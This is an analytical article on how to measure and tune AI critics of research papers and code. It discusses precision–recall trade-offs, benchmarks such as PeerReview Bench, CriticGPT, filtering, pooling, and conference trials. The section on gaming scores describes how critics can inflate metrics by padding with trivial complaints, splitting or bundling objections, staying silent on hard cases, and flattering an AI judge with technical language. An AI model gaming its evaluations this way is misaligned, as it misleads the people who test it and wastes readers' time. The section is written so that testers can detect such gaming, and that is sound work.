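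Trivial complaints therefore need their own term. If *p* is now the probability that a complaint is valid and important, and *q* the probability that it is correct but trivial, the critic should report it when:

*p* > (*c* + *k* − *q*(*c* − *t*)) / (*b* + *c*)

With the same weights and a penalty of 0.25 for a trivial complaint, a critic should make a complaint that has a 22% chance of being important and a 40% chance of being trivial, because the minimum chance of being important is 20% in this case. If the complaint could only be important or false, the minimum would be 25% and the critic should leave it out. A critic that gives only the probability that a complaint is correct can't apply this rule, because that number combines the chance of being important with the chance of being trivial.

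The rule also explains the break-even value of 3.4. Assume that the aggressive critic makes all of the cautious critic's complaints plus 88 others. Of those 88, 20 are valid, or 23%, which is the threshold when a catch is worth 3.4 false complaints. But the 88 are unlikely to be equally doubtful. Suppose that 15 of the 20 valid ones are among the 30 in which the critic is most confident. Adding only those 30 to the cautious critic's complaints would catch 75 flaws with 27 false complaints. If a catch is worth two false complaints, the net benefit is 123, compared with 108 for the cautious critic and 80 for the aggressive one. A tester who compares only those two settings could miss the best one between them.

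All of this assumes that the values of complaints add up. But a second complaint about the same flaw is worth almost nothing, and an author who has just read ten false complaints may not read the eleventh carefully. A critic that makes many complaints should therefore use a higher threshold than the formula gives.

### How PeerReview Bench calculates F1

PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues released in May 2026, scores each critic by F1, which combines precision, as rated by an AI judge, with recall of the human referees' good complaints. With a limit of five complaints per paper, GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5%.

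In an ordinary F1, the same valid complaints count towards both precision and recall. In PeerReview Bench, a valid complaint that no referee made raises precision but not recall. Multiplying each critic's average number of complaints by its precision shows the effect, but only roughly, because both figures are averages over 78 papers.

| Critic | Complaints per paper | Good, according to the AI judge | Others | F1 |
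|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, limit of 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, limit of 5 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4, limit of 15 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 58.6% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 51.7% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 47.9% |

With the limit of five, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about the same number of good complaints, but Claude made six times as many other complaints. Claude's F1 is still nine points higher because its complaints matched more of what the referees had written. If the referees' complaints are a good guide to importance, Claude may have noticed more of the important problems. But an author who already has the referees' reports and wants to know what the referees missed would learn little from this F1.

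The limit on complaints also affects the ranking. With a limit of fifteen, GPT-5.4 moves from well below Claude Opus 4.7 to the top of the table. This casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' conclusion that newer models aren't consistently better. One of their examples is GPT-5.4, which scored six points lower than GPT-5.2 with the limit of five. But GPT-5.4 had higher precision and made fewer complaints, so it may just have been more cautious. The fall from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to explain this way, since recall dropped from 38% to 14% while the number of complaints only fell from 4.2 to 3.3.

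When a critic's precision is already high, raising it further adds little to F1. If every complaint by GPT-5.4 had been good, its precision would have risen by six points, but its F1 with the limit of five would have risen by only 0.6 points. A six-point rise in recall would have added about seven points to F1. The easiest way to raise the score was therefore to make more of the complaints that referees typically make.

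Net benefit can favor the longer reviews even when F1 does not. OpenAIReview's F1 is eleven points lower than that of GPT-5.4 with the limit of fifteen, but according to the AI judge, it made about 3.7 more good complaints and 7.6 more bad ones per paper. It would be the better choice for a reader who thinks a good complaint is worth more than about two bad ones, provided that few of its good complaints repeat each other.

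These figures all rely on an AI judge that was probably lenient, especially towards GPT-5.2. Replacing the judge's precision with the scientists' figures from the earlier experiment lowers GPT-5.2's F1 from 47.4% to 42.0%, Claude Opus 4.5's from 50.9% to 44.6%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 44.1% to 43.0%. GPT-5.2 falls from second to third. The calculation shows how much the ranking can depend on the judge, although the scientists rated a different set of reviews by these models and gaps of one or two points mean little.

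Two smaller choices also affect the scores. The benchmark keeps duplicates in the list of referees' complaints, so a problem that three referees raised counts three times. Kim and colleagues do this deliberately because they regard repetition as a sign of importance, and it works as a crude severity weight. They also say that they calculate F1 for each paper and then average it, but the published scores exactly match F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. Averaging the separate F1 scores can't give a higher result, usually gives a lower one, and could rank the critics differently.

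### How critics can game the scores

A developer who trains or tunes a critic for a particular score may end up with one that scores well but isn't useful. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training for high scores favours whatever produces them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which presents OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, contractors rated whether a critique caught a particular bug and whether it left out any serious problems. The paper notes that a model can typically raise both ratings by writing long critiques that cover many points. The contractors therefore also rated whether the critique contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

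Adding precision to the score doesn't fully solve the problem. The next table shows four changes to the cautious critic's output. Net benefit adds 4 for each catch, subtracts 1 for each false complaint and subtracts 0.5 for checking any complaint. Typos and repeated complaints are worth nothing.

| Output | Complaints | Precision | Recall | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72 | 83% | 60% | 0.70 | 192 |
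| 100 real typos added | 172 | 93% | 60% | 0.73 | 142 |
| Each valid complaint split in two | 132 | 91% | 60% | 0.72 | 162 |
| 20 guesses added, 8 of them valid | 92 | 74% | 68% | 0.71 | 202 |
| One safe complaint only | 1 | 100% | 1% | 0.02 | 3.5 |

Listing typos or splitting one complaint into several raises F1 but makes the critique worse for its reader. The guesses raise both F1 and net benefit, because a 40% chance of a catch is worth taking under these weights. If a catch were worth only 1, the same guesses would lower net benefit from 12 to −2 but still raise F1.

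A tester can keep complaints about typos from raising a critic's score by using strict precision, which counts trivial complaints as failures. The LUNA16 challenge has a useful rule against splitting: if several marks hit the same nodule, only the one with the highest score counts. Similarly, a tester can merge complaints about the same flaw before calculating precision, but should still count the time it takes to read the repetitions.

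Another LUNA16 rule would be risky to use when testing critics. The challenge counts marks on real but irrelevant findings as neither hits nor false marks. That is fair to software that marks something harmless on a scan. But if a tester treated trivial complaints the same way, a critic could report any number of typos without affecting its recall at a fixed number of false complaints.

A limit on the number of complaints prevents padding and splitting but encourages bundling, where a critic puts several objections into one complaint. In PeerReview Bench, one complaint can match several of the referees' complaints, so a broad one can raise recall with little penalty. Bundling also makes matching harder. When Jin checked how well a model had matched AI complaints to official ones, 59% of the errors involved a complaint that combined another complaint's objection with additional demands. Testers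 can split bundled complaints into single criticisms before applying the limit, as long as they do the same for every critic.

A critic that makes very few complaints, all of them correct, has perfect precision but a very low F1. Staying silent works better as a way to raise precision when a tester averages precision over papers. Precision is undefined for a paper with no complaints, so if the tester leaves such papers out of the average, the critic can raise its precision by making no complaints about papers that are difficult for it. Testers can reveal this by reporting how many papers received no complaints.

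A critic can also raise its score by writing in a way that appeals to the judge. Kim and colleagues examined every case in which GPT-5.4, acting as judge, contradicted two scientists who agreed about whether a complaint was correct. It rejected 41 correct complaints, 29 of them by humans, and accepted 13 incorrect ones, 10 of them by AI critics. In one case, Gemini 3.0 Pro had claimed that a paper's method for estimating correlations was mathematically impossible. The judge agreed, but both scientists knew that the paper had a correction for the problem. Precise technical language seems to have made the judge more likely to accept complaints, and a critic trained against such a judge would learn to use more of it.

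Net benefit is harder for critics to game, but testers can abuse it more easily by waiting for the results and then choosing weights that make a favoured critic win. The cautious critic is ahead when each catch is worth 3, and the aggressive one is ahead when each catch is worth 4. Testers should either fix the weights before the test or publish the value per catch at which the ranking changes.

### A minimum report

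Readers with different needs require more than a single score, but a short table can be enough. It should give recall and precision by severity, the number of complaints per paper, and the relative weight of precision and recall at which the critics' ranking changes. The table below gives these figures for the two critics, with 95% intervals in brackets. The aggressive critic is entirely invented, as is the split between important and minor flaws.

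| | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, important flaws | 67% (49–81%) | 73% (56–86%) |
| Recall, minor flaws | 57% (45–68%) | 83% (72–90%) |
| Precision, all valid complaints | 83% (73–90%) | 50% (42–58%) |
| Precision, important complaints only | 28% (19–39%) | 14% (9–20%) |
| Complaints per paper | 7.2 | 16.0 |
| Important, minor and false, per paper | 2.0, 4.0, 1.2 | 2.2, 5.8, 8.0 |

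If catching any flaw is equally valuable, the aggressive critic is better when a catch is worth more than 3.4 false complaints. If only catching important flaws has value, it is better when such a catch is worth more than 34 false complaints. But the intervals for important flaws overlap so much that the aggressive critic may not catch more of them. If it doesn't, a reader who cares only about important flaws gains nothing from its additional false complaints, however much they value a catch.

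The break-even value is uncertain too. Bianchi and colleagues based the recall of 60% on 90 planted errors, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With the same precision, the break-even value would be 2.3 if the cautious critic's recall were 50% and 6.6 if it were 70%, so publishing only "3.4" makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every flaw as independent evidence. A critic that misunderstands a paper may miss several of its flaws and make several false complaints about it. To account for this, the tester can resample whole papers. This means drawing a random set of papers from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculating every figure, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how much the figures vary. *Lung Nodule Detection and False Positive Reduction Using Multi-View and Background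 Images* resamples whole scans in the same way. Copies of the same paper should be resampled together, so the 15 altered copies that Bianchi's team used provide only five independent units, too few for a reliable interval.

Medical imaging also offers a good model for reporting the trade-off. *Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans* gives recall at five settings, with intervals and separate figures for different kinds of nodule. Recall rises from 66% to 77% as false marks on nodule-free scans increase from one per sixteen scans to one per scan. At the most sensitive setting, the system made 1.72 false marks per scan on scans with nodules. If AI critics behave similarly, counting false complaints only on clean copies will understate the number made about flawed papers, so testers should count them on both.

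## Shifting the balance by filtering, verifying and pooling

Asking a critic for more or fewer complaints changes its operating point without making it better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones. Other changes improve the critic, letting it catch more flaws with the same number of false complaints, or the same flaws with fewer. In an early example from 2024, OpenAI tried both kinds of change on its code critic, CriticGPT.

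### CriticGPT

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes how paid contractors produced the training data. Each contractor took a ChatGPT answer, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

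The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

A finished critique was a list of quotations from the code, each with a comment. To control its length, OpenAI used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. A program made CriticGPT start additional quotations, produced 28 candidates in total, and chose the one with the highest value of:

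reward model's score + length bonus × number of quotations

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* presents adjusting a per-quotation bonus in the critique's score as a way to set how aggressively the critic looks for problems. This works without retraining. Suppose a critique with three quotations scores 2.0 and one with six scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the first wins by 2.3 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the second wins by 3.2 to 2.9.

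The length bonus produced longer critiques, which missed fewer serious bugs but more often contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Part of this increase comes from the counting method, because contractors recorded whether a critique contained any invented bug. If each comment has a 10% chance of being false, 34% of four-comment critiques and 57% of eight-comment critiques will contain a false comment, even though precision is the same.

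Training improved both precision and recall. OpenAI compared CriticGPT, without the search, with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. CriticGPT scored higher on both measures for bugs that contractors had found in their ordinary work.

Adding a person also helped. Some contractors reviewed code with CriticGPT's critique already filled in, and they often deleted comments but less often added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, which no setting of the length bonus achieved. Contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs but missed many more real ones. The contractors in the teams probably helped because they could run the code and look things up in manuals. This filter is slow, since contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

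OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of GPT-5-Codex, still relies on a trained critic whose comments a person can reject. The main change is that it can search the whole code repository and run programs, whereas CriticGPT read one short piece of code. Trębacz and colleagues report that giving the reviewer access to the repository works much better than showing it only the changed lines, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI chose to favour precision over recall, and its own developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. Neither percentage measures precision, because developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

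### A second pass can help or hurt

Many AI critics have a second pass that rereads each complaint and deletes the doubtful ones. Deleting complaints can't raise recall, so designers usually let the critic produce many complaints and then filter them. Whether this works better than a cautious critic depends on how well the second pass separates valid complaints from false ones.

The table applies two invented filters to the complaints of the two critics from the scoring example, which reviewed papers with 100 flaws in total. The strong filter deletes 85% of the false complaints and 10% of the valid ones. The weak filter deletes 50% of the false complaints and 25% of the valid ones.

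| Output | Flaws caught | False complaints | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious critic | 60 | 12 | 83% |
| Aggressive critic | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Aggressive critic, strong filter | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Aggressive critic, weak filter | 60 | 40 | 60% |

With the strong filter, the aggressive critic catches more flaws than the cautious one and makes no more false complaints. With the weak filter, it catches the same number of flaws but makes over three times as many false complaints, so the developer would have done better with the cautious critic.

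To find out which kind of filter a critic has, a tester needs to judge the complaints before and after the second pass. Published figures usually cover only the complaints that remain afterward. For example, the 83.2% precision of Bianchi's GPT-5 checker reflects its search and second pass combined.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 'coarse, an open-source critic in which several agents read a paper and an editorial pass then merges and filters their comments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, 'coarse caught 20.7% of the planted errors, while a single prompt to the same model caught 31.0%. 'coarse also did worse than the single prompt with the three other models tested on both. The editorial pass may have removed many false complaints, but nobody measured that. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the editorial pass, because the two critics read the paper differently.

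For the second pass, it seems sensible to use a model from a different company, which may not share the first model's mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether models favoured critics from their own company when judging if a critic had caught a planted error. On astrophysics papers, judges credited critics from their own company less often than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points, and on machine-learning papers there was no clear difference. This is reassuring about favouritism, but these judges had a description of each planted error. A second pass has no such description, so a misunderstanding shared by both models could do more damage there.

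### Instructions that name the errors

Changing the prompt can also change both error rates, as Zubeldia's three prompts show. They are the one-sentence request, the 471-word prompt that names the planted error types, and Skepthical's instructions, which run to nearly 6,000 words. Each cell below gives recall on the astrophysics papers, then the share of definite complaints about clean copies that the judges called false.

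| Critic | One sentence | 471 words | Nearly 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5%, 8.7% | 68.9%, 17.1% | 61.3%, 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7%, 1.0% | 52.5%, 19.3% | 53.3%, 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9%, 7.0% | 20.9%, 27.3% | 37.3%, 5.6% |
| Claude Code | 28.8%, 7.4% | 53.1%, 16.7% | 61.0%, 3.5% |

The 471-word prompt raised every critic's recall, but the share of false complaints nearly doubled for GPT-5.5 and more than doubled for the others, mostly because of mistaken objections to the mathematics. The longer instructions avoided most of the false complaints and kept most or all of the gain in recall for three of the critics, but GPT-5.5's recall fell almost to where it had started.

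On the machine-learning papers, the three single models had about the same false shares with the longer instructions as with the 471-word prompt. Only Claude Code improved on both recall and false share in both fields when it got the long instructions instead of a one-sentence prompt. On machine learning, its recall more than doubled while its false share went from 7.4% to 6.8%. Its ability to run calculations may explain this, but the experiment can't separate that from its other advantages, such as working in several steps.

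### Quotations, calculations and cited papers

A program can easily enforce a rule that every complaint must quote the paper. In one part of Skepthical, a model looks for numbers that conflict across distant sections, and the program discards any finding whose quotation it can't locate, which removes complaints about text that doesn't exist.

Requiring quotations doesn't remove complaints that misunderstand real text. The AI critics in the study by Kim and colleagues had to support each complaint with quotations, and scientists still judged 14% to 18% of the complaints incorrect. The mistaken complaint about the air-quality paper, for example, quoted a real sentence. Claims that something is missing are especially hard to check this way because there is no passage to quote. A strict quotation rule might even stop a critic from reporting real omissions, which is already difficult for critics.

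Calculations are stronger evidence. For most numerical checks, Skepthical has Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 separately list statements, each with a quotation of at least eight words. A program keeps a statement only if both models give the same passage, the same number and the same kind of check. GPT-4.1 then reads the passage without being told the number and must report the same one. If the numbers match, ordinary code does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row, so the models have to agree only on what the paper says, not on whether it is wrong.

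The drawback is that errors escape if the models never select them for checking. Zubeldia's team had Claude trace which sections of Skepthical's reviews contained the errors it found in the astrophysics papers. The section on numbers contained 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the whole review identified. For the citation section, Skepthical checks at most 13 cited claims per paper against their sources, and that section contained 11 of the 21 citation errors. The mathematics section, which relies on algebra software, contained only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. Most of the mathematical errors were in the general part of the review, written by models that had simply read the whole paper.

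Skepthical had one of the lowest shares of false complaints in both fields, but Zubeldia's team did not test it with the checks switched off. It is therefore unknown how much algebra software, executed code and retrieved papers contributed to that low share. The experiments do show an effect on recall, mainly for numbers and citations in astrophysics.

Running code can also prove less than it seems to. One AI critic in Kim's study objected that a method for simulating molecules might fail on certain inputs, ran the relevant step on such an input, and got an error. This showed that the step can fail, but not that the paper's own simulations ever came close to such an input, which an editor would want to know.

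### Pooling several critics

Different critics catch partly different flaws, so together they catch more than the best critic alone. In a study published in June 2026, Nguyen's team ran OpenAIReview with six models. Together the six caught 83.3% of the planted errors, while the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% (a gain of 11.7 points, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 15.1). In Litvak's test, run between March and June 2026, all the systems together caught 93 of 100 errors and the best one caught 71. In Kim's study, three AI critics together raised 59% of the referees' fully positive complaints, while one alone raised 36%.

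Adding a critic can never lower a pool's recall, even if the new critic guesses at random. Neither Nguyen's team nor Litvak measured the pool's precision, so these results don't show that pooling makes a better critic.

Pooling the eleven runs in Litvak's main results gives 3,641 findings about ten papers, or 364 per paper, compared with 51 for the best run alone. Many of these must be duplicates. The runs made 589 catches of only 93 different errors, so each caught error appeared in about six runs. If the other findings overlapped as much, merging duplicates would leave about 575 in total. But GPT-5.5 without reasoning produced 704 findings by itself, so unless that run repeated itself a lot, the findings that matched no planted error overlapped less than the catches did. Even after duplicates were merged, an author would probably have to read well over 70 findings per paper.

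A model with high recall can still add little to a pool of other models. In Nguyen's test of six models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-best recall, but it commented on an average of only 0.73 paragraphs per paper that no other model commented on, while GPT-5.5 commented on 6.36 such paragraphs.

### Keeping every complaint or requiring two votes

To see how false complaints add up, suppose three critics each catch 60 of 100 flaws and make 12 false complaints. The developer can keep every complaint or only those that at least two critics make.

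In the rows for independent critics, all flaws are equally easy to find and no two critics make the same false complaint. In the rows for similar critics, each critic has a 90% chance of catching each of 50 easy flaws and a 30% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. Six of the 12 false complaints are misunderstandings that all three critics share.

| Rule | Flaws caught | False complaints | Precision |
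|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 60 | 12 | 83% |
| Independent critics, keep everything | 94 | 36 | 72% |
| Independent critics, two votes | 65 | 0 | 100% |
| Similar critics, keep everything | 83 | 24 | 78% |
| Similar critics, two votes | 59 | 6 | 91% |

Requiring two votes improves both measures over a single critic when the critics are independent. If the critics are similar, it halves the number of false complaints and leaves recall almost unchanged. If all three were identical, both rules would give the same result as one critic.

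The almost unchanged recall hides a shift in which flaws get through. A single critic catches 15 of the 50 hard flaws on average, and the two-vote rule catches only 11, while keeping everything catches 33. In general, if each of three independent critics has a probability *r* of catching a flaw, at least two of them catch it with probability:

3*r*² − 2*r*³

This is larger than *r* only if *r* is above one half. At 27%, roughly the share of a referee's complaints that one AI critic raised in Kim's study, the two-vote rule would reduce recall to 18%. Voting therefore favours flaws that most critics would catch anyway. The same formula applies to mistakes. If each critic has an 80% chance of making a particular mistake, the resulting false complaint passes the vote 90% of the time.

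Pooling all the critics' complaints works better with cautious critics than with aggressive ones. Three independent critics like the cautious one catch 34 more flaws than one does and make 24 more false complaints. Three like the aggressive critic, which catches 80 flaws and makes 80 false complaints, would catch 19 more flaws and make 160 more false complaints.

### Why AI critics repeat one another

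The favourable results for independent critics matter little if real critics tend to make the same criticisms. For each paper, Kim's team paired every complaint by one reviewer with every complaint by another. In about 21% of the pairs from two AI critics, both complaints made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with 3.1% of the pairs from two referees.

The sevenfold gap overstates the difference, because AI critics wrote shorter lists (an average of 4.2 complaints, against 8.8 for referees). If two lists of four complaints are identical, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match (25%), but if two lists of nine are identical, only 9 of 81 do (11%). After a rough correction for length, each AI critic's complaint had about three times as many matches in another AI critic's list as a referee's complaint had in another referee's list.

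That is still a large difference. Of the scientists' 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI critics, 28 were about the critics repeating one another. Some of the repetition probably comes from the set-up, because all three models had the same instructions and tools and had to choose at most five complaints, whereas editors often pick referees for their different specialities.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that AI reviewers show a "hivemind effect". They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. For 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the similarity between two reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, averaging 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude,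 compared with 0.47 for humans.

This measure can't separate a shared complaint from a shared style. But the similarity within papers stood out more when Baumann's team looked only at weaknesses and questions, so polite summaries don't fully explain it. The stock phrase "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable human phrase reached 1%. A question that suits almost any paper could easily get two votes without either critic having noticed anything specific to the one under review.

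The effect was weaker in reviews that people had submitted. Detection software classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The average similarity across papers was 0.486 for these and 0.467 for the others. AI may also have partly written some of the others, which would make the difference look smaller.

AI critics can overlap less in what they catch if they work differently. On citation and numerical errors in astrophysics, the correlation between what Skepthical caught and what Claude Code with detailed instructions caught was only about 0.04, even though both use Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical always reads cited papers, while Claude Code wrote its own calculations. Across all error types, the overlap estimated earlier implies that together they caught about 146 of the 177 errors, or 82%, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. Both had a false share below 4% on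 clean copies. Even if merging duplicates halved the combined list, its false share would stay below 8%, so pooling these two critics probably gives a real improvement and not just a longer list.

### What agreement is worth

A complaint that two critics share is more likely to be valid only if the second critic repeats valid complaints more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of one critic's complaints are valid, and a second critic repeats 40% of the valid ones. If it repeats only 10% of the false ones, a shared complaint has a 94% chance of being valid. If it repeats 30% of the false ones, the chance is 84%, and if it repeats 40%, the chance stays at 80%.

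In Kim's study, AI complaints that matched a referee's were correct barely more often than the rest, so even agreement with people was weak evidence that a complaint was correct. Unclear passages may have misled both referees and AI critics, and some matched complaints marked incorrect may have been vaguely worded objections to real problems.

Agreement between two AI critics could be even weaker evidence, because similar models are more likely to share a misunderstanding. Baumann's team found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The models mostly agreed on something other than what the referees were responding to. Three AI critics that all recommend rejection therefore deserve much less trust than three independent opinions would.

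Referees who consult an AI critic also become less independent of one another. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper in *Management Science*, models this for journals that show every referee the same AI report. Each referee's score is a mixture of their own judgement and the AI's, with weight *w* on the AI's. If the errors of the AI and of the referees are independent, the average of *m* referees has an error variance of:

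*w*² × (AI's error variance) + (1 − *w*)² × (one referee's error variance) / *m*

More referees reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose the AI and each referee have an error variance of 1, and referees give the AI report half the weight. Sharing the report then lowers the error variance of the referees' average from 1 to 0.5 with one referee, leaves it at 0.33 with three, and raises it from 0.17 to 0.29 with six. Sharing therefore helps a journal with one or two referees per paper and hurts a journal with four or more, unless it saves the referees enough time to judge better.

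The model is about scores, but complaints can spread in the same way. If a false complaint in the AI report turns up in three referees' reports, the editor sees what looks like a consensus. To avoid this, a journal could have the referees write their complaints before they read the AI report.

A developer who wants to use agreement as a filter should first test it on the critics in question, by having experts judge a sample of complaints that two critics share and a sample that only one makes. If the complaints in both samples are valid equally often, a second vote adds nothing, and the money is better spent on a check that brings in new evidence, such as a calculation or the text of the cited paper.

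## Choosing the balance for the use

Filters and extra checks can improve a critic, but someone still has to decide how many doubtful complaints it should pass on. The right number depends mostly on who has to check them. An author can often dismiss a false complaint in minutes because they know where the paper answers it. A stranger who sees the same complaint in a public list of errors may believe it.

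| Use | Who checks the complaints | Main cost of a miss | Main cost of a false complaint | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author checking a draft | The author | The error reaches referees or readers | Minutes of the author's time | High recall |
| Extra report for a referee or editor | Someone who did not write the paper | Smaller, since human referees also read the paper | Time, and an unfair objection that others may repeat | A short list of serious complaints |
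| Gate that can reject papers | Perhaps nobody | A flawed paper goes on to review | Rejection of a sound paper | Almost no false alarms, or a human check of each one |
| Public search for errors | The accused authors and outside experts | The error stays in the literature | Harm to reputations, and experts' time | Checking before publication |
| Code review for developers | The developer | A bug goes into use | Interruption and loss of trust | High precision |
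| Automatic checks during AI training | A program | The model learns to make the error | Some distorted training | High recall |

### An author checking a draft

Authors gain a lot from a valid complaint and usually lose little from a false one. Suppose checking a complaint takes seven minutes, the average in the experiment with *Nature* papers, and a real problem adds two hours to the author's work if a referee finds it first. If false complaints do no other harm, the author should want to see any complaint with more than about a 6% chance of being valid (7 minutes divided by 120).

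Authors report that AI critics find real problems in their drafts. In January 2026, shortly before the ICML submission deadline, Google offered authors its Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on Gemini models. According to Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, about 4,500 papers received feedback and 869 authors answered a survey. Of the respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. The second figure is harder to interpret, since an unreasonable request can also lead to a new experiment. The organisers published no figure for false complaints.

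King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI and human comments on 124 drafts that had been sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors then judged the reviews blind, and both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

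In King and Worthington's study, the rate of incorrect claims was about a third as high in the AI reviews as in the human ones. But in Kim's experiment with December 2025 models, the top-rated referees were wrong less often than any AI critic. The difference may be due to a newer model, different papers, or a different way of checking claims. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

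In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many of his fellow mathematicians already run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He also reports that a search for counterexamples in mathematics preprints found major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Authors' own AI checks may explain the drop, but the later figure represents only two papers, and the newer papers may differ in other ways.

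Even an author won't read a very long list of comments. According to Princeton's (2025) notes on a talk by Ben Golub, a co-creator of the commercial critic Refine, authors should ask the tool for at most 10 comments. An author who wants higher recall can deal with those and then ask for more. Inexperienced authors need more caution, because they may not recognise when a confidently worded objection is wrong.

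### A referee or editor with an extra report

Referees and editors know a paper less well than its author does, so they take longer to dismiss a false complaint and may repeat it as their own. A missed flaw matters less when other people are also looking for flaws, though the planted-error experiments show that they miss many too.

AAAI ran the largest trial of such a report for its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The rules in AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* prevented the AI review from screening out papers. It contained no score or recommendation, authors could reply to it, and humans made every decision. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper.

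Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses. The table compares the average ratings of AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Quality of the review | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
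| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Not making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents thus saw the AI reviews as having higher recall and lower precision than the human ones. But participation was voluntary, and at a conference with almost 23,000 papers, only 575 of the responses were authors' ratings of AI reviews. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the ratings. The thoroughness score may partly reflect length, since padding alone raised ratings in the NeurIPS experiment.

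Among committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, but even that is a lot for a review costing less than a dollar, if the changes were improvements. The pilot can't show whether they were, because every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

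ICLR's trial in autumn 2024 had a comparison group, but its AI critic commented on the referees' reports instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Their system, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, checked for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper. Two model calls proposed suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicky ones, and a fifth formatted the rest.

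The suggestions then had to pass four automatic tests, which checked that they were constructive, addressed the referee instead of the author, added something to what the referee had written, and followed the required format. If they failed, the system tried once more. If they failed again, it sent nothing, which happened for 829 reviews.

None of the four tests checked whether a suggestion was true. For that, the system relied on the fourth model call and on a rule that it could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper. The rule lowered recall, because the system rarely commented on misunderstandings. Most of its suggestions were for referees to be more specific.

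Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted fewer than one in five of the suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, but the pairs came only from referees who had adopted most of the suggestions they received. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system was meant to make reviews clearer, not to change decisions, so this result isn't a failure.

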